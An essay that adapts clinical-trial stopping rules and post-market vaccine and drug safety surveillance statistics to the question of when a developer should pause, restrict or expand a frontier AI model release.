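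Committees also have options between continuing and stopping. Partway through HERS, the data on blood clots in the veins crossed the boundary for harm. The committee kept the trial going but had the investigators inform every participant, change the protocol to reduce the risk, and publish the clotting data. In CONSENSUS II, a trial of enalapril after heart attacks, the committee learned at an early meeting that among patients whose blood pressure had fallen sharply after the first dose, 11 of 60 on enalapril had died, compared with none of 16 on placebo. The investigators slowed the infusion and excluded patients with low blood pressure. A release team could similarly restrict the feature or type of use behind the reports of harm before pausing the whole model.

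### Expanding and pausing a release

Stopping a trial for benefit resembles expanding access to a model, because both expose more people to something new on the claim that it is good enough, and both are hard to undo once people rely on it. Stopping a trial for harm resembles pausing a model release, because both limit further exposure.

One medical argument for a low harm bar applies poorly to frontier models. The Coronary Drug Project could drop oestrogen on weak evidence of harm because the drug no longer had a realistic prospect of benefit. A released model is usually already useful to people, so a false pause deprives them of that benefit, although some may be able to return to the previous model.

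Other differences make early action easier for a release team. A pause is reversible, and the team doesn't have to convince a whole profession before it acts. It can also use the pause to collect late reports and check for errors, which is how the oxygen trial's committee discovered that its signal was false. But the team can't learn during a pause whether a real early trend would reverse, as the one in HERS did, because that requires further use.

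A rule that demands strong early evidence suits the decision to expand a release better than the decision to pause one. Suppose the release team will expand only once it can rule out that the new model is twice as harmful as the old one, and it tests this with the five-look O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. A model as safe as its predecessor should produce 10 reports by the first look, but the team would need to see two or fewer. By the second look, such a model should produce 20 reports in total, and the team would need to see 20 or fewer. The rule would hold back nearly every model at the first look and let many safe ones through at the second.

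With 17 reports at the first look, the team could not expand the release under this rule. It should also pause only if the reports cross a separate harm bound. Otherwise, it can keep the model at its current share of users and collect more data.

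## How vaccine and drug surveillance sets the bar after release

Trials of a new vaccine are too small to reveal very rare harms, so health authorities keep monitoring it after release. Their situation resembles a model release team's more closely than a trial committee's does, because the product is already in wide use, serious harms are rare, and new data arrive every week.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes two late discoveries of harm that pushed US agencies towards monitoring in near real time. More than 500,000 infants received RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, before it was withdrawn. Studies found that it raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, more than 20-fold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. The painkiller Vioxx left the US market in 2004, though some researchers argue that its risks to the heart were visible up to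 four years earlier. In 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health organisations whose records link vaccinations to later diagnoses, made near real-time monitoring routine.

Safety monitoring after release has different priorities from a trial. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, compare three measures of a monitoring rule: its power, its time to signal (how much exposure passes before it detects a real harm), and how long monitoring lasts if it finds nothing. Trial designers care most about power and length, because recruiting patients is expensive and a short delay in detecting harm affects only the patients in the trial. After release, a few more months of monitoring costs little, but a few weeks' delay in detecting harm can affect a great many people. Kulldorff and Silva therefore rank power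 first, time to signal second, and length last.

### A flat threshold for a continuous stream

The Datalink's statisticians began with the sequential probability ratio test, one of the rules that Martens and Logan compared for trials. They soon found that the result depended on which two rates of harm they compared. Davis recalls that they got opposite results when they tested one new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling.

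Suppose the records show 120 cases where 100 were expected. That count is about 6.5 times as probable if the vaccine raises the risk by 20% as if it has no effect. But it is far less probable if the vaccine doubles the risk than if it has no effect, so a team that tests only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine is safe.

Martin Kulldorff's solution was the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It lets the data choose the alternative. Let μ be the number of cases expected so far if the product is harmless, and c the number observed. If the product multiplies the risk by RR, the expected number becomes RR × μ. For rare independent events, the ratio of the two probabilities is

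LR = e^((1 − RR)μ) × RR^c.

This ratio is largest when RR equals c/μ, the relative risk actually observed. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ), whenever c is greater than μ.

The user supplies a baseline rate, which determines the expected number of cases, μ; a total false-alarm probability, α; and an upper limit on the length of monitoring, T, also measured in expected cases. The test signals as soon as LLR reaches a critical value, which stays constant throughout monitoring. If μ reaches T first, monitoring ends without a signal.

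With α at 5%, Kulldorff and Silva calculate a critical value of 3.47 for a maximum monitoring length of T = 10, 3.82 for T = 50 and 4.32 for T = 1,000. Monitoring for a hundred times as long therefore raises the bar only modestly, but the team still has to choose an end point in advance.

A safe model would be expected to produce 50 reports over the example rollout, so T = 50. At the first look the team had 17 reports and expected 10, so the LLR is −7 + 17 × ln(1.7), or 2.02. The data are about 7.5 times as probable under the observed increase as under no increase. The test would not signal, because the critical value is 3.82, which corresponds to a ratio of about 46.

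It would have signalled at 20 reports. By the time a safe model would have produced 20 reports, the test needs 34, and by 50 it needs 71. The O'Brien–Fleming rule needs 25, 35 and 65 at the same points, so it is stricter early and more lenient late. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because that rule allows 2.5% false pauses and checks only five times.)

Except at very small counts, an LLR of 3.82 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.8. MaxSPRT's threshold is therefore nearly flat, like Pocock's, but higher to account for continuous checking.

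MaxSPRT has become the usual choice for vaccines. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 vaccine safety studies published between 2018 and mid-2024 and found that 61% used MaxSPRT or one of its variants. More than half tested their data weekly. The review found no comparable study of a product other than a vaccine. Gandhi and colleagues, who all work for Pfizer, suggest that vaccines suit the method because exposure is brief, the harms being monitored tend to appear soon afterwards, and many people are vaccinated quickly.

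### Why surveillance spends its budget early

Trials usually spend most of their allowed false-alarm probability late, following a convex curve. *Sequential and SequentialDesign* (2018), by Maro, Fireman and colleagues, presents methods for Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring medical products. It describes the curve that minimises time to signal as concave, which means spending more of that probability early.

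Surveillance can recover lost power by running longer. Maro and colleagues give an example in which a drug doubles the risk of an outcome, and investigators compare its users with an equal number of people taking another drug. Every design has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the harm. The outcome counts combine both groups.

| Number of tests | Longest possible monitoring | Average time to signal |
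|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 78 outcomes | 78 outcomes |
| Two | 84 outcomes | 57.5 outcomes |
| Four | 92 outcomes | 50.4 outcomes |
| After every outcome | 112 outcomes | 44.2 outcomes |

Continuous testing detects the harm after 43% fewer outcomes than a single test, but monitoring runs 44% longer if it finds nothing. Silva and Kulldorff conclude in *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* that surveillance systems should obtain data as often as possible and test as soon as new data arrive.

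A release team can follow only part of that advice. It can check reports daily, but it has limited room to extend monitoring to make up for lost power, because a developer may replace a frontier model within months, while a vaccine may stay in use for many years.

Sentinel's software lets investigators set the shape of spending with a single number, ρ. In the usual form of this family, the budget spent by information fraction t is α × t^ρ. In the first fifth of the monitoring period, a rule spends 45% of its budget with ρ at 0.5, 20% with ρ at 1, and 4% with ρ at 2. Even with ρ at 2, acting early is far easier than under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, which spends less than one part in 10,000 by then.

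Sentinel chose 0.5 for its pilot, which looked for angioedema, a dangerous swelling under the skin, in people taking ACE inhibitors, blood pressure drugs already known to cause it. Maro and colleagues planned to monitor at most 112 cases, but the first look at matched patients already contained 453, with 349 among people taking ACE inhibitors and 104 among those taking beta-blockers. With a difference that large between the two groups, any of these spending curves would have produced a signal. If a product spreads much faster than its data arrive, the delay before the first look can matter more than the shape of the boundary.

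Investigators can also calculate the best spending function instead of picking one from a family. In *Optimal alpha spending for sequential analysis with binomial data*, Silva, Kulldorff and Yih (2020) used linear programming to find the function with the shortest expected time to signal for a given false-alarm rate and power. They report that the resulting functions outperform the Wald, Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming methods.

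"Optimal" here means that the calculation minimises time to signal at a target relative risk, which the user must specify, according to the method's software manual, R Documentation's *Optimal.Binomial*. A team that optimises for a fourfold increase in harm may not do well against a 30% increase. The user can instead choose to minimise the expected length of monitoring, which is closer to what a trial sponsor wants.

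The size of the harm matters just as much in choosing between the standard curves. The FDA has monitored Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after influenza vaccination every season since 2008. In tests of several spending plans on US Medicare data, a Pocock-type plan signalled earliest when vaccination raised the risk by at least 50%, but it would have missed an increase of 25%, about the size seen in earlier seasons. Constant and O'Brien–Fleming-type plans were more likely to detect increases that small, and constant spending performed reasonably well across the range.

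A low bar for early evidence is better for catching large harms, which hurt the most people per week of delay. A team mainly worried about small increases in a common harm has less reason to set the early bar low, because no rule can detect those increases quickly.

### Why the first report should not trigger a signal

With extreme early spending, a single report can be enough to trigger the rule, as in standard MaxSPRT. In the example rollout, this happens if the report arrives before a safe model would be expected to produce 0.008 reports, which is roughly the first 1/6,000 of the planned exposure.

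A harmless model has a 0.8% chance of producing a report that soon. Signals on the second or third report add another 0.9%. By direct calculation, about a third of the test's 5% false-alarm probability comes from signals on three reports or fewer, all within the first 1% of the rollout.

Kulldorff and Silva tested a simple remedy. Monitoring still starts with the first user, but the rule cannot signal until a minimum number of cases has occurred. Ruling out the earliest false alarms allows a lower critical value afterward, with the same overall probability of a false alarm. With T = 50, requiring four cases reduces the critical value from 3.82 to 3.46. The table shows their results for T = 50, with time to signal measured as the number of cases that would be expected by then if the product were harmless.

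| Minimum cases | Chance of detecting a 1.5-fold risk | Time to signal, 1.5-fold risk | Time to signal, 2-fold risk | Time to signal, 4-fold risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 20.5 | 8.9 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 82.9% | 19.8 | 8.5 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 84.7% | 19.4 | 8.2 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 86.3% | 19.4 | 8.5 | 2.52 |

Raising the minimum from one case to three improves every column. Raising it further still speeds the detection of small increases in risk but delays the detection of large ones. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases, or four if a single number is wanted. They describe the gain in speed as modest but see no reason to forgo it.

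Requiring a minimum number of cases before raising a signal also helped in a trial run of vaccine monitoring with British primary care records, described by Maro and colleagues. The system looked for Guillain–Barré syndrome after about 533,000 doses of influenza vaccine in the 2013–14 season. If vaccination had tripled the risk, the system would have had a 55% chance of detecting the increase with no minimum and a 65% chance with a minimum of four cases. If vaccination had doubled the risk, the chances would have been only 25% and 33%. The system raised no signal that season, but because its power was so low, the absence of a signal was weak evidence of safety.

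Requiring a few reports before signaling delays detection much less than waiting for a scheduled first look. Kulldorff and Silva also examined rules that begin testing only after a certain amount of exposure, and they advise against any deliberate delay. Suppose a model in the rollout is four times as harmful as its predecessor. With continuous checks and a minimum of three reports, the signal comes, on average, after about six reports of serious harm. If the team instead waits for a first look scheduled for when the predecessor would have produced 10 reports, it will have received about 40.

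A minimum of four reports is also a much lower bar than the first O'Brien–Fleming boundary. It blocks signals only at the very start of a release, when one or two reports can look like an enormous relative risk. It therefore supports a short period of caution, but not a bar that stays very high through the first fifth of the rollout.

### Nine false signals in ten

The Vaccine Safety Datalink's early record suggests that chance is not the main cause of false alarms. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring in a population of 9.2 million. The system tracked five vaccines, with five to seven possible harms for each. It raised ten signals, and investigators found that nine were spurious.

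The tenth led to a change in national policy. Davis describes such a case, involving a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who received it had about twice the risk of seizures of those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended separate injections for the first dose in children under four, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

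Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone should have produced one or two false signals, but there were nine. Besides chance, the causes Yih and colleagues list include imprecise background rates, changes over time in how often a condition occurred or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups, and diagnoses recorded incorrectly.

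Davis gives an example from the system's development. Researchers compared an older whooping cough vaccine with a newer one that they expected to cause fewer seizures, but the newer one appeared to cause more. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures in the meantime. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine was safer, as expected. A developer that releases a new model with a more prominent reporting button could similarly mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in harm.

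A high early bar gives little protection against a wrong baseline, because the surplus of reports it produces grows as data accumulate. Suppose the team in the rollout has underestimated the normal rate of reports, and a safe model produces 60 over the whole period instead of 50. The O'Brien–Fleming rule pauses the model at 65 reports in the final look. By direct calculation, it would wrongly pause the model more than a quarter of the time, mostly near the end. Lowering the bar as evidence accumulates makes sense only if the baseline is as trustworthy as the growing count makes it seem.

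Other errors occur mostly early in a rollout. Gandhi and colleagues point out that early recipients of a vaccine may be at higher risk than later ones, and that media attention can increase reporting. During the early rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, monitoring showed a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome that did not persist. The increase may have been real but smaller than it first appeared, since the FDA added a warning about the syndrome to the vaccine's label in 2021.

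Surveillance teams treat a signal as a reason to investigate. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of US children, tested 15 health outcomes every month with MaxSPRT and described the method as rapid screening with limited control for other explanations. Most of the Vaccine Safety Datalink's false signals ended with an internal investigation and did not interrupt vaccination. False signals would be much more disruptive for a release team that paused automatically at every signal.

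### Late reports and changing counts

Reporting delays can hide a harm in the first weeks, because the observed count omits cases that have not yet reached the database, while the expected count assumes complete data. Researchers can wait for the missing records, and Gandhi and colleagues note that some Datalink studies have waited 12 weeks. That was too slow during the COVID-19 pandemic, so *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* instead multiplied the expected number of cases by the share that should have reached the database by each monthly analysis.

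The same correction could change the decision in the rollout. If only 60% of reports normally arrive by the first look, the team should compare its 17 reports with 6 expected reports, not 10. The LLR then rises from 2.0 to 6.7, which is above the unchanged critical value of 3.82.

Counts can also shrink when investigators correct a diagnosis or discover that a patient had not been exposed. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) simulates a sequential test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. One wrongly included case raised the rate to 8.5%, and three raised it to 17%.

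Their solution is to decide in advance how many misclassified cases the rule should tolerate and raise the threshold to match. They applied it to real data on a product with a known side effect. At the first look there were 20 cases, 16 of them in the treated group. The usual threshold was 16, so the test signalled. Allowing for one misclassified case raised the threshold to 17, so the test could not have signalled until a later look. In simulations of this kind of two-group comparison, allowing for each additional misclassified case delayed the detection of a doubled risk by about nine cases, counting both groups. The delay was only about two cases when the simulations compared one group with a known baseline, as the team in the rollout does.

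This is a good argument for a somewhat higher bar at the start, when one bad record makes the most difference. But the threshold rises by only a case or two, and a team can estimate the right allowance by checking how much its past counts were later revised. If the team can verify each serious report within hours, it may need no allowance.

### Six cases and a ten-day pause

Authorities sometimes have to decide before a formal system has enough data. In 2005, doctors reported a small cluster of Guillain–Barré cases after vaccination with Menactra, a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents. The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts voluntary reports from anyone and has no comparison group. According to Davis, the Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and showed no increase in risk. Its numbers were still small, but federal agencies found them reassuring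 enough to let vaccination continue.

By contrast, on 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot in the brain, combined with low platelet levels. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then. All six patients were women between 18 and 48.

The agencies relied on expert judgement rather than a stopping boundary, but even six early cases can meet a strict statistical standard if the condition almost never occurs otherwise. Even if one case had been expected at the normal rate, observing six would give a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 5.75. That exceeds the MaxSPRT critical value for every length of monitoring that Kulldorff and Silva tabulate, and six cases also meet their suggested minimum.

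The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning about the clots. By then they had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses, so the known rate had roughly doubled during the pause. They allowed vaccination to resume because they judged the vaccine's benefits to outweigh a risk they now accepted as real. The pause had also given them time to find more cases and tell doctors how to recognise and treat the condition.

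## How unequal error costs set the height of the bar

Pausing a vaccine for ten days over six cases makes sense if missing a real harm would be worse than pausing needlessly. Most people would probably accept the same reasoning for a frontier model. This imbalance between the two errors is a reason to lower the bar throughout the rollout. It doesn't by itself justify reversing the O'Brien–Fleming slope so that the bar is lowest in the first days, because it doesn't give early evidence any special weight.

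### The probability of harm that justifies a pause

Let L be the loss from continuing with a harmful model instead of pausing it, and let C be the cost of pausing a safe model instead of letting it run. If the model is harmful with probability p, continuing has an expected loss of p × L and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

p > C/(C + L).

If a missed harm and a false pause are equally bad, the team should pause once harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false pause, the threshold falls to a 10% probability of harm, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

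Medical decision theory has the same formula for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though doctors have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty about a suspicious lung lesion before starting chemotherapy.

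L and C, like B and H, are each the difference between two outcomes. A harmful model may still be useful, so if it would do damage worth 10 and good worth 1 over the period a pause would cover, L is 9. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probabilities and the losses. If p is the probability that a model doubles the rate of serious harm, L should be the full loss from that doubling. Reducing L because the doubling might not happen would count that uncertainty twice, since p already includes it.

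### From a probability to a number of reports

A release team sees reports, not probabilities, so it needs to convert the threshold into evidence. Let π be the probability of harm that the team assigned before the release. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the data are if the model is harmful than if it is safe. Multiplying the prior odds, π/(1 − π), by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. The team should therefore pause when

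likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (C/L).

*Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives the same rule for a general choice between two actions.

Suppose testing before release left a 1% probability that the model is harmful, and a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false pause. The likelihood ratio required to justify a pause is then 99/20, or about 5. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, the required ratio is 1, so the team was already indifferent between pausing and continuing before it saw any data. If a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad, the team should not have released the model.

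In the example rollout, if the model is twice as harmful as its predecessor, the 17 reports at the first look are about 6 times as probable as they would be if it were equally safe. That raises the probability of harm from a prior of 1% to 5.7%. The threshold at a cost ratio of 20 is 4.8%, so the team should pause, even though it still thinks the model is probably safe. With 16 reports, the likelihood ratio would be only 3, and the team should continue.

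A low prior probability of harm can offset unequal error costs. If a team considers a missed harm 20 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, but starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the model is safe, it still needs evidence about five times as likely under harm as under safety to justify pausing.

### The same reduction at every look

The formula has no term for time, so if π, C and L stay the same, the team needs the same likelihood ratio at every look. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, credits this result to the statistician Jerome Cornfield. In 1966, Cornfield showed that minimising the weighted cost of the two errors always leads to a single cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and that the same principle applies to sequential trials.

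The table shows how a constant cut-off affects the rollout when the prior probability of harm is 1% and the harm to detect is a doubling. It compares treating both errors as equally bad with treating a missed harm as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary pause.

| Look | Reports expected if safe | Reports needed, equal costs | z-score | Reports needed, 20 to 1 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 3.8 | 17 | 2.2 |
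| 2 | 20 | 36 | 3.6 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 3.7 | 46 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 65 | 4.0 | 61 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 79 | 4.1 | 75 | 3.5 |

Treating missed harm as the worse error lowers the bar by four or five reports at every look. Measured in evidence, the bar keeps the same shape from look to look.

On the p-value scale, though, the 20-to-1 rule is easy-early, since its z-score threshold climbs from 2.2 to 3.5. Four reports change the z-score more when a safe model should have produced 10 than when it should have produced 50, so lowering the bar by the same number of reports at every look lowers the z-score threshold more at early looks. The upward slope also depends on the harm the team is looking for. By the fifth look, a z-score of 2.2 means about 66 reports, which is much closer to the 50 expected from a safe model than to the 100 expected from one that is twice as harmful. The same p-value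 is therefore weaker evidence of a doubling late in the rollout than early on. MaxSPRT's threshold, by contrast, is nearly flat, and unequal costs lower it in z-scores at every look.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 25, 35 and 45 reports at the first three looks. As evidence for a doubling, these counts have likelihood ratios of about 1,500, 71 and 3. With a prior of 1%, a team that follows the boundary is acting as if a missed harm were a fifteenth as bad as a false pause at the first look, 1.4 times as bad at the second, and 30 times as bad at the third. A constant ratio between the two errors, however unequal, cannot justify such a steep drop in the required evidence, so the team would have to explain why the ratio changes so quickly, or why it distrusts early reports.

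### Setting alpha from costs

Most trial designers start with a conventional false-alarm rate and then choose a sample size that gives adequate power. Grieve reviews work that starts with the costs and treats both error rates as results. Let ω be the cost of a type I error divided by the cost of a type II error, multiplied by the prior odds if the two hypotheses are not equally probable. Let θ be the z-score that the study should produce on average if the effect is real. For a single test on normally distributed data, the cheapest false-alarm rate is

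α = Φ(−ln(ω)/θ − θ/2).

Grieve applies this to a trial in restless legs syndrome with 64 patients per group, for which θ is 2.83. The conventional design allows a 2.5% chance of a false positive and about a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Even for someone who considers a false positive three times as bad as a missed effect, 2.5% is too strict for this trial, because the best rates are 3.6% for false positives and 15% for missed effects.

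The best-known application is to drug approval, where a type I error means approving an ineffective drug with side effects and a type II error means rejecting an effective one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best type I error rate for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the standard 2.5%, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

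Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They score a disease's severity from 0 to 1 by adding the deaths it causes to the years people live with disability from it, then dividing by the number of people affected. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on the same measure. They then choose the sample size and the threshold together to minimise the expected harm to patients, including those who receive a bad drug during the trial and those who wait longer for a good one.

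| Disease | Severity | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

A patient with pancreatic cancer loses about ten times as much when a good drug is rejected as when a bad one is approved, so the calculation accepts many more false approvals. Above about 200,000 patients, the number of patients makes little difference to the best false-approval rate, because both kinds of error affect more people as that number grows. By analogy, if a model's harm and benefit both grow with its number of users, its popularity alone shouldn't change the bar for pausing it much.

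These figures depend heavily on the prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug has a 50% chance of working. If they raise that to 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best false-alarm rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. If a release team can't say whether its prior for harm is 1% or 3%, its cost-based α is likely to be just as unstable.

Even so, the method shows how each bar trades needless pauses against missed harm. At the first look of the rollout, the equal-cost bar of 22 reports would pause 0.07% of safe models and catch 36% of those that are twice as harmful. The 20-to-1 bar of 17 reports would pause 2.7% of safe models and catch 78% of the harmful ones. A team that adopts a 2.5% false-pause rate by convention is also choosing a cost ratio, probably without knowing what it is.

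### What a pause costs

The most obvious part of C is the benefit that users lose while a safe model is unavailable. If they can return to the previous model, they lose only the new model's added benefit. Users who have built a product or a daily routine around the new model lose more, and their number grows as the rollout continues.

Some arguments about pausing concern AI development as a whole rather than a single release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project weighs similar considerations and reaches the opposite conclusion. He would pause AI research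 and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seems determined to race regardless. Pausing one release for ten days delays its benefits by about ten days, so C for that decision is far smaller than either argument might suggest.

During a pause, users may switch to a less careful rival's model. If the paused model was safe, any extra harm from the rival's model adds to C. If the paused model was harmful, the switch means the pause prevents less harm, so L is smaller. Both effects raise the bar for pausing.

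Developers already consider rivals in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and that OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through "marginal risk". It also warns that if one company adopts weaker triggers, others face pressure to match it. The same could happen with C. Each developer could cite the others as a reason to pause less readily, and all their bars would rise together. A team that counts rivals should therefore estimate how many users would switch and how much worse the alternative is.

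The developer's lost revenue is harder to justify including in C. Much of it reflects benefits that users lose, which C already includes, and the rest is a private loss that the people harmed by a model have no reason to bear. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and describes companies racing for market share and investment as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". That worry applies here because a developer that sets C itself can justify almost any bar.

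*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) takes a different approach to that problem in drug regulation. It recommends setting the false-approval rate at roughly a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the revenue from approval. For a drug that costs $50 million to test and would earn $1 billion, the rate should be about 1.25%. The more a company stands to gain, the stronger the evidence it must provide, because a large reward makes it worthwhile to test drugs that probably don't work. By this logic, high expected revenue is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before expanding a release, but not more evidence of harm before pausing one.

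A team can also reduce C by choosing a milder action. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) assigns each of several possible actions its own threshold, based on the differences in costs between that action and the next stronger one. Suppose that restricting a single feature costs a tenth as much as a full pause and prevents 40% of the loss. With a prior of 1% and a cost ratio of 20, the team should restrict the feature at 15 reports by the first look, and pause the whole model at 18. At 17 reports, the team should therefore restrict the feature, although it should pause the model if a full pause were the only option.

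### What a missed harm costs

L includes harm to people who never chose to use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack that it made easier. Unlike participants in a trial, these people have not consented to the risk, and they may get none of the benefit, so a developer that listens mainly to its customers will tend to set L too low.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the damage from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. L is also defined as a difference, but for a pause, the harm to subtract is what would still happen during the pause.

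Their inputs vary widely. One estimate puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. Using the first figure instead of the second would make L about 30 times as large.

The number of reports needed falls slowly as L rises, because it depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. In the rollout, each doubling of L lowers the bar by one report, so a thirtyfold error in L would move the bar by about five. The team can tolerate that when it expects 50 reports, but not when it is watching for an event so rare that five cases would already be a disaster.

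Irreversible harm, such as a death or a stolen database, counts in full toward L because ending the release later won't undo it. But L includes only harm that a pause can prevent. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), people who have downloaded them can keep using the model whatever the developer does. L may then be small even if the total damage is enormous. This kind of irreversibility is a reason for caution before release, when the developer can still prevent the loss.

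### If the loss has no limit

One objection to this method is that L may be effectively unlimited for the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI systems. As L grows, the threshold C/(C + L) falls towards zero. Any report, however weak, would then require a pause, and the calculation would be useless.

Taken literally, the objection would prevent any model from being released. If L is infinite and the prior probability of harm is above zero, the expected loss from release is infinite before the first report arrives. Pausing a model can also carry some risk of catastrophe, if users move to a more dangerous rival. Both losses are then infinite, so their ratio is undefined and the team has to compare probabilities instead.

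For large but finite losses, a better answer is to keep a separate calculation for each harm. A report of bad medical advice is about equally probable whether or not the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its likelihood ratio for that catastrophe is therefore close to 1, and it should barely change the catastrophe's probability. With separate calculations, the enormous L for a pandemic doesn't affect the team's decision about medical advice. But if there is a credible report that the model has given someone working instructions for a pathogen, the objection's conclusion seems right, and that single case should be enough to pause the release.

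Keeping the harms separate doesn't remove the need for a very low prior. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a false pause, its probability has to be below one in a million before release makes sense. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far safety tests can lower such a probability by comparing a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run of 458 test prompts with no harmful output reduces the odds that the model is the worse one tenfold. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts reduces those odds by less than a quarter. If it is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve them.

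Kaur finds that better tests help much more than longer ones. If a skilled attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attack reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 9, and two independent failures reduce them by a factor of 81. A developer worried about catastrophic harm would gain more from a few tests of this quality before release than from any change to the early bar for pausing.

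## What should make the bar rise or fall over time

If the prior and the losses from wrongly pausing and wrongly continuing stay the same, the team needs the same likelihood ratio at every look. The bar should rise or fall only if conditions change, and several do during a rollout: less use remains ahead, more people use the model each day, and some come to depend on it. How the bar should move also depends on the size of harm the team is looking for and on what it believed before the release.

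### The slope of a constant bar

The 20-to-1 rule, with a threshold of about 5, showed that a constant likelihood ratio can be easy-early in p-values. Other thresholds give other slopes. With μ reports expected from a safe model and c received, the likelihood ratio for a doubling of harm is e^(−μ) × 2^c. For this to reach a threshold A, the surplus of reports must be at least

c − μ = 1.44 × ln A + 0.44 × μ.

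Dividing by √μ turns the surplus into a z-score:

z = 1.44 × ln A/√μ + 0.44 × √μ.

As data accumulate, the term containing the threshold A falls and the other term rises. The z-score needed to cross the bar is lowest when the expected number of reports, μ, is about 3.3 × ln A, so the bar falls until that point and rises after it. If A is 5, the lowest point comes at about five expected reports, before the first look. If A is 1,000, it comes near the second look.

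| Look | Reports needed, threshold 5 | z-score | Reports needed, threshold 1,000 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.2 | 25 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 32 | 2.7 | 39 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 46 | 2.9 | 54 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 61 | 3.3 | 68 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 75 | 3.5 | 83 | 4.7 |

The higher threshold would suit a team that considers a missed harm 20 times as bad as a false pause, but sees only one chance in 20,000 that the model is twice as harmful as its predecessor. Without rounding up to whole reports, this threshold starts and ends at a z-score of about 4.5. So even when a team is this confident that the model isn't twice as harmful, the bar stays roughly flat, whereas O'Brien–Fleming's falls from 4.56 to 2.04.

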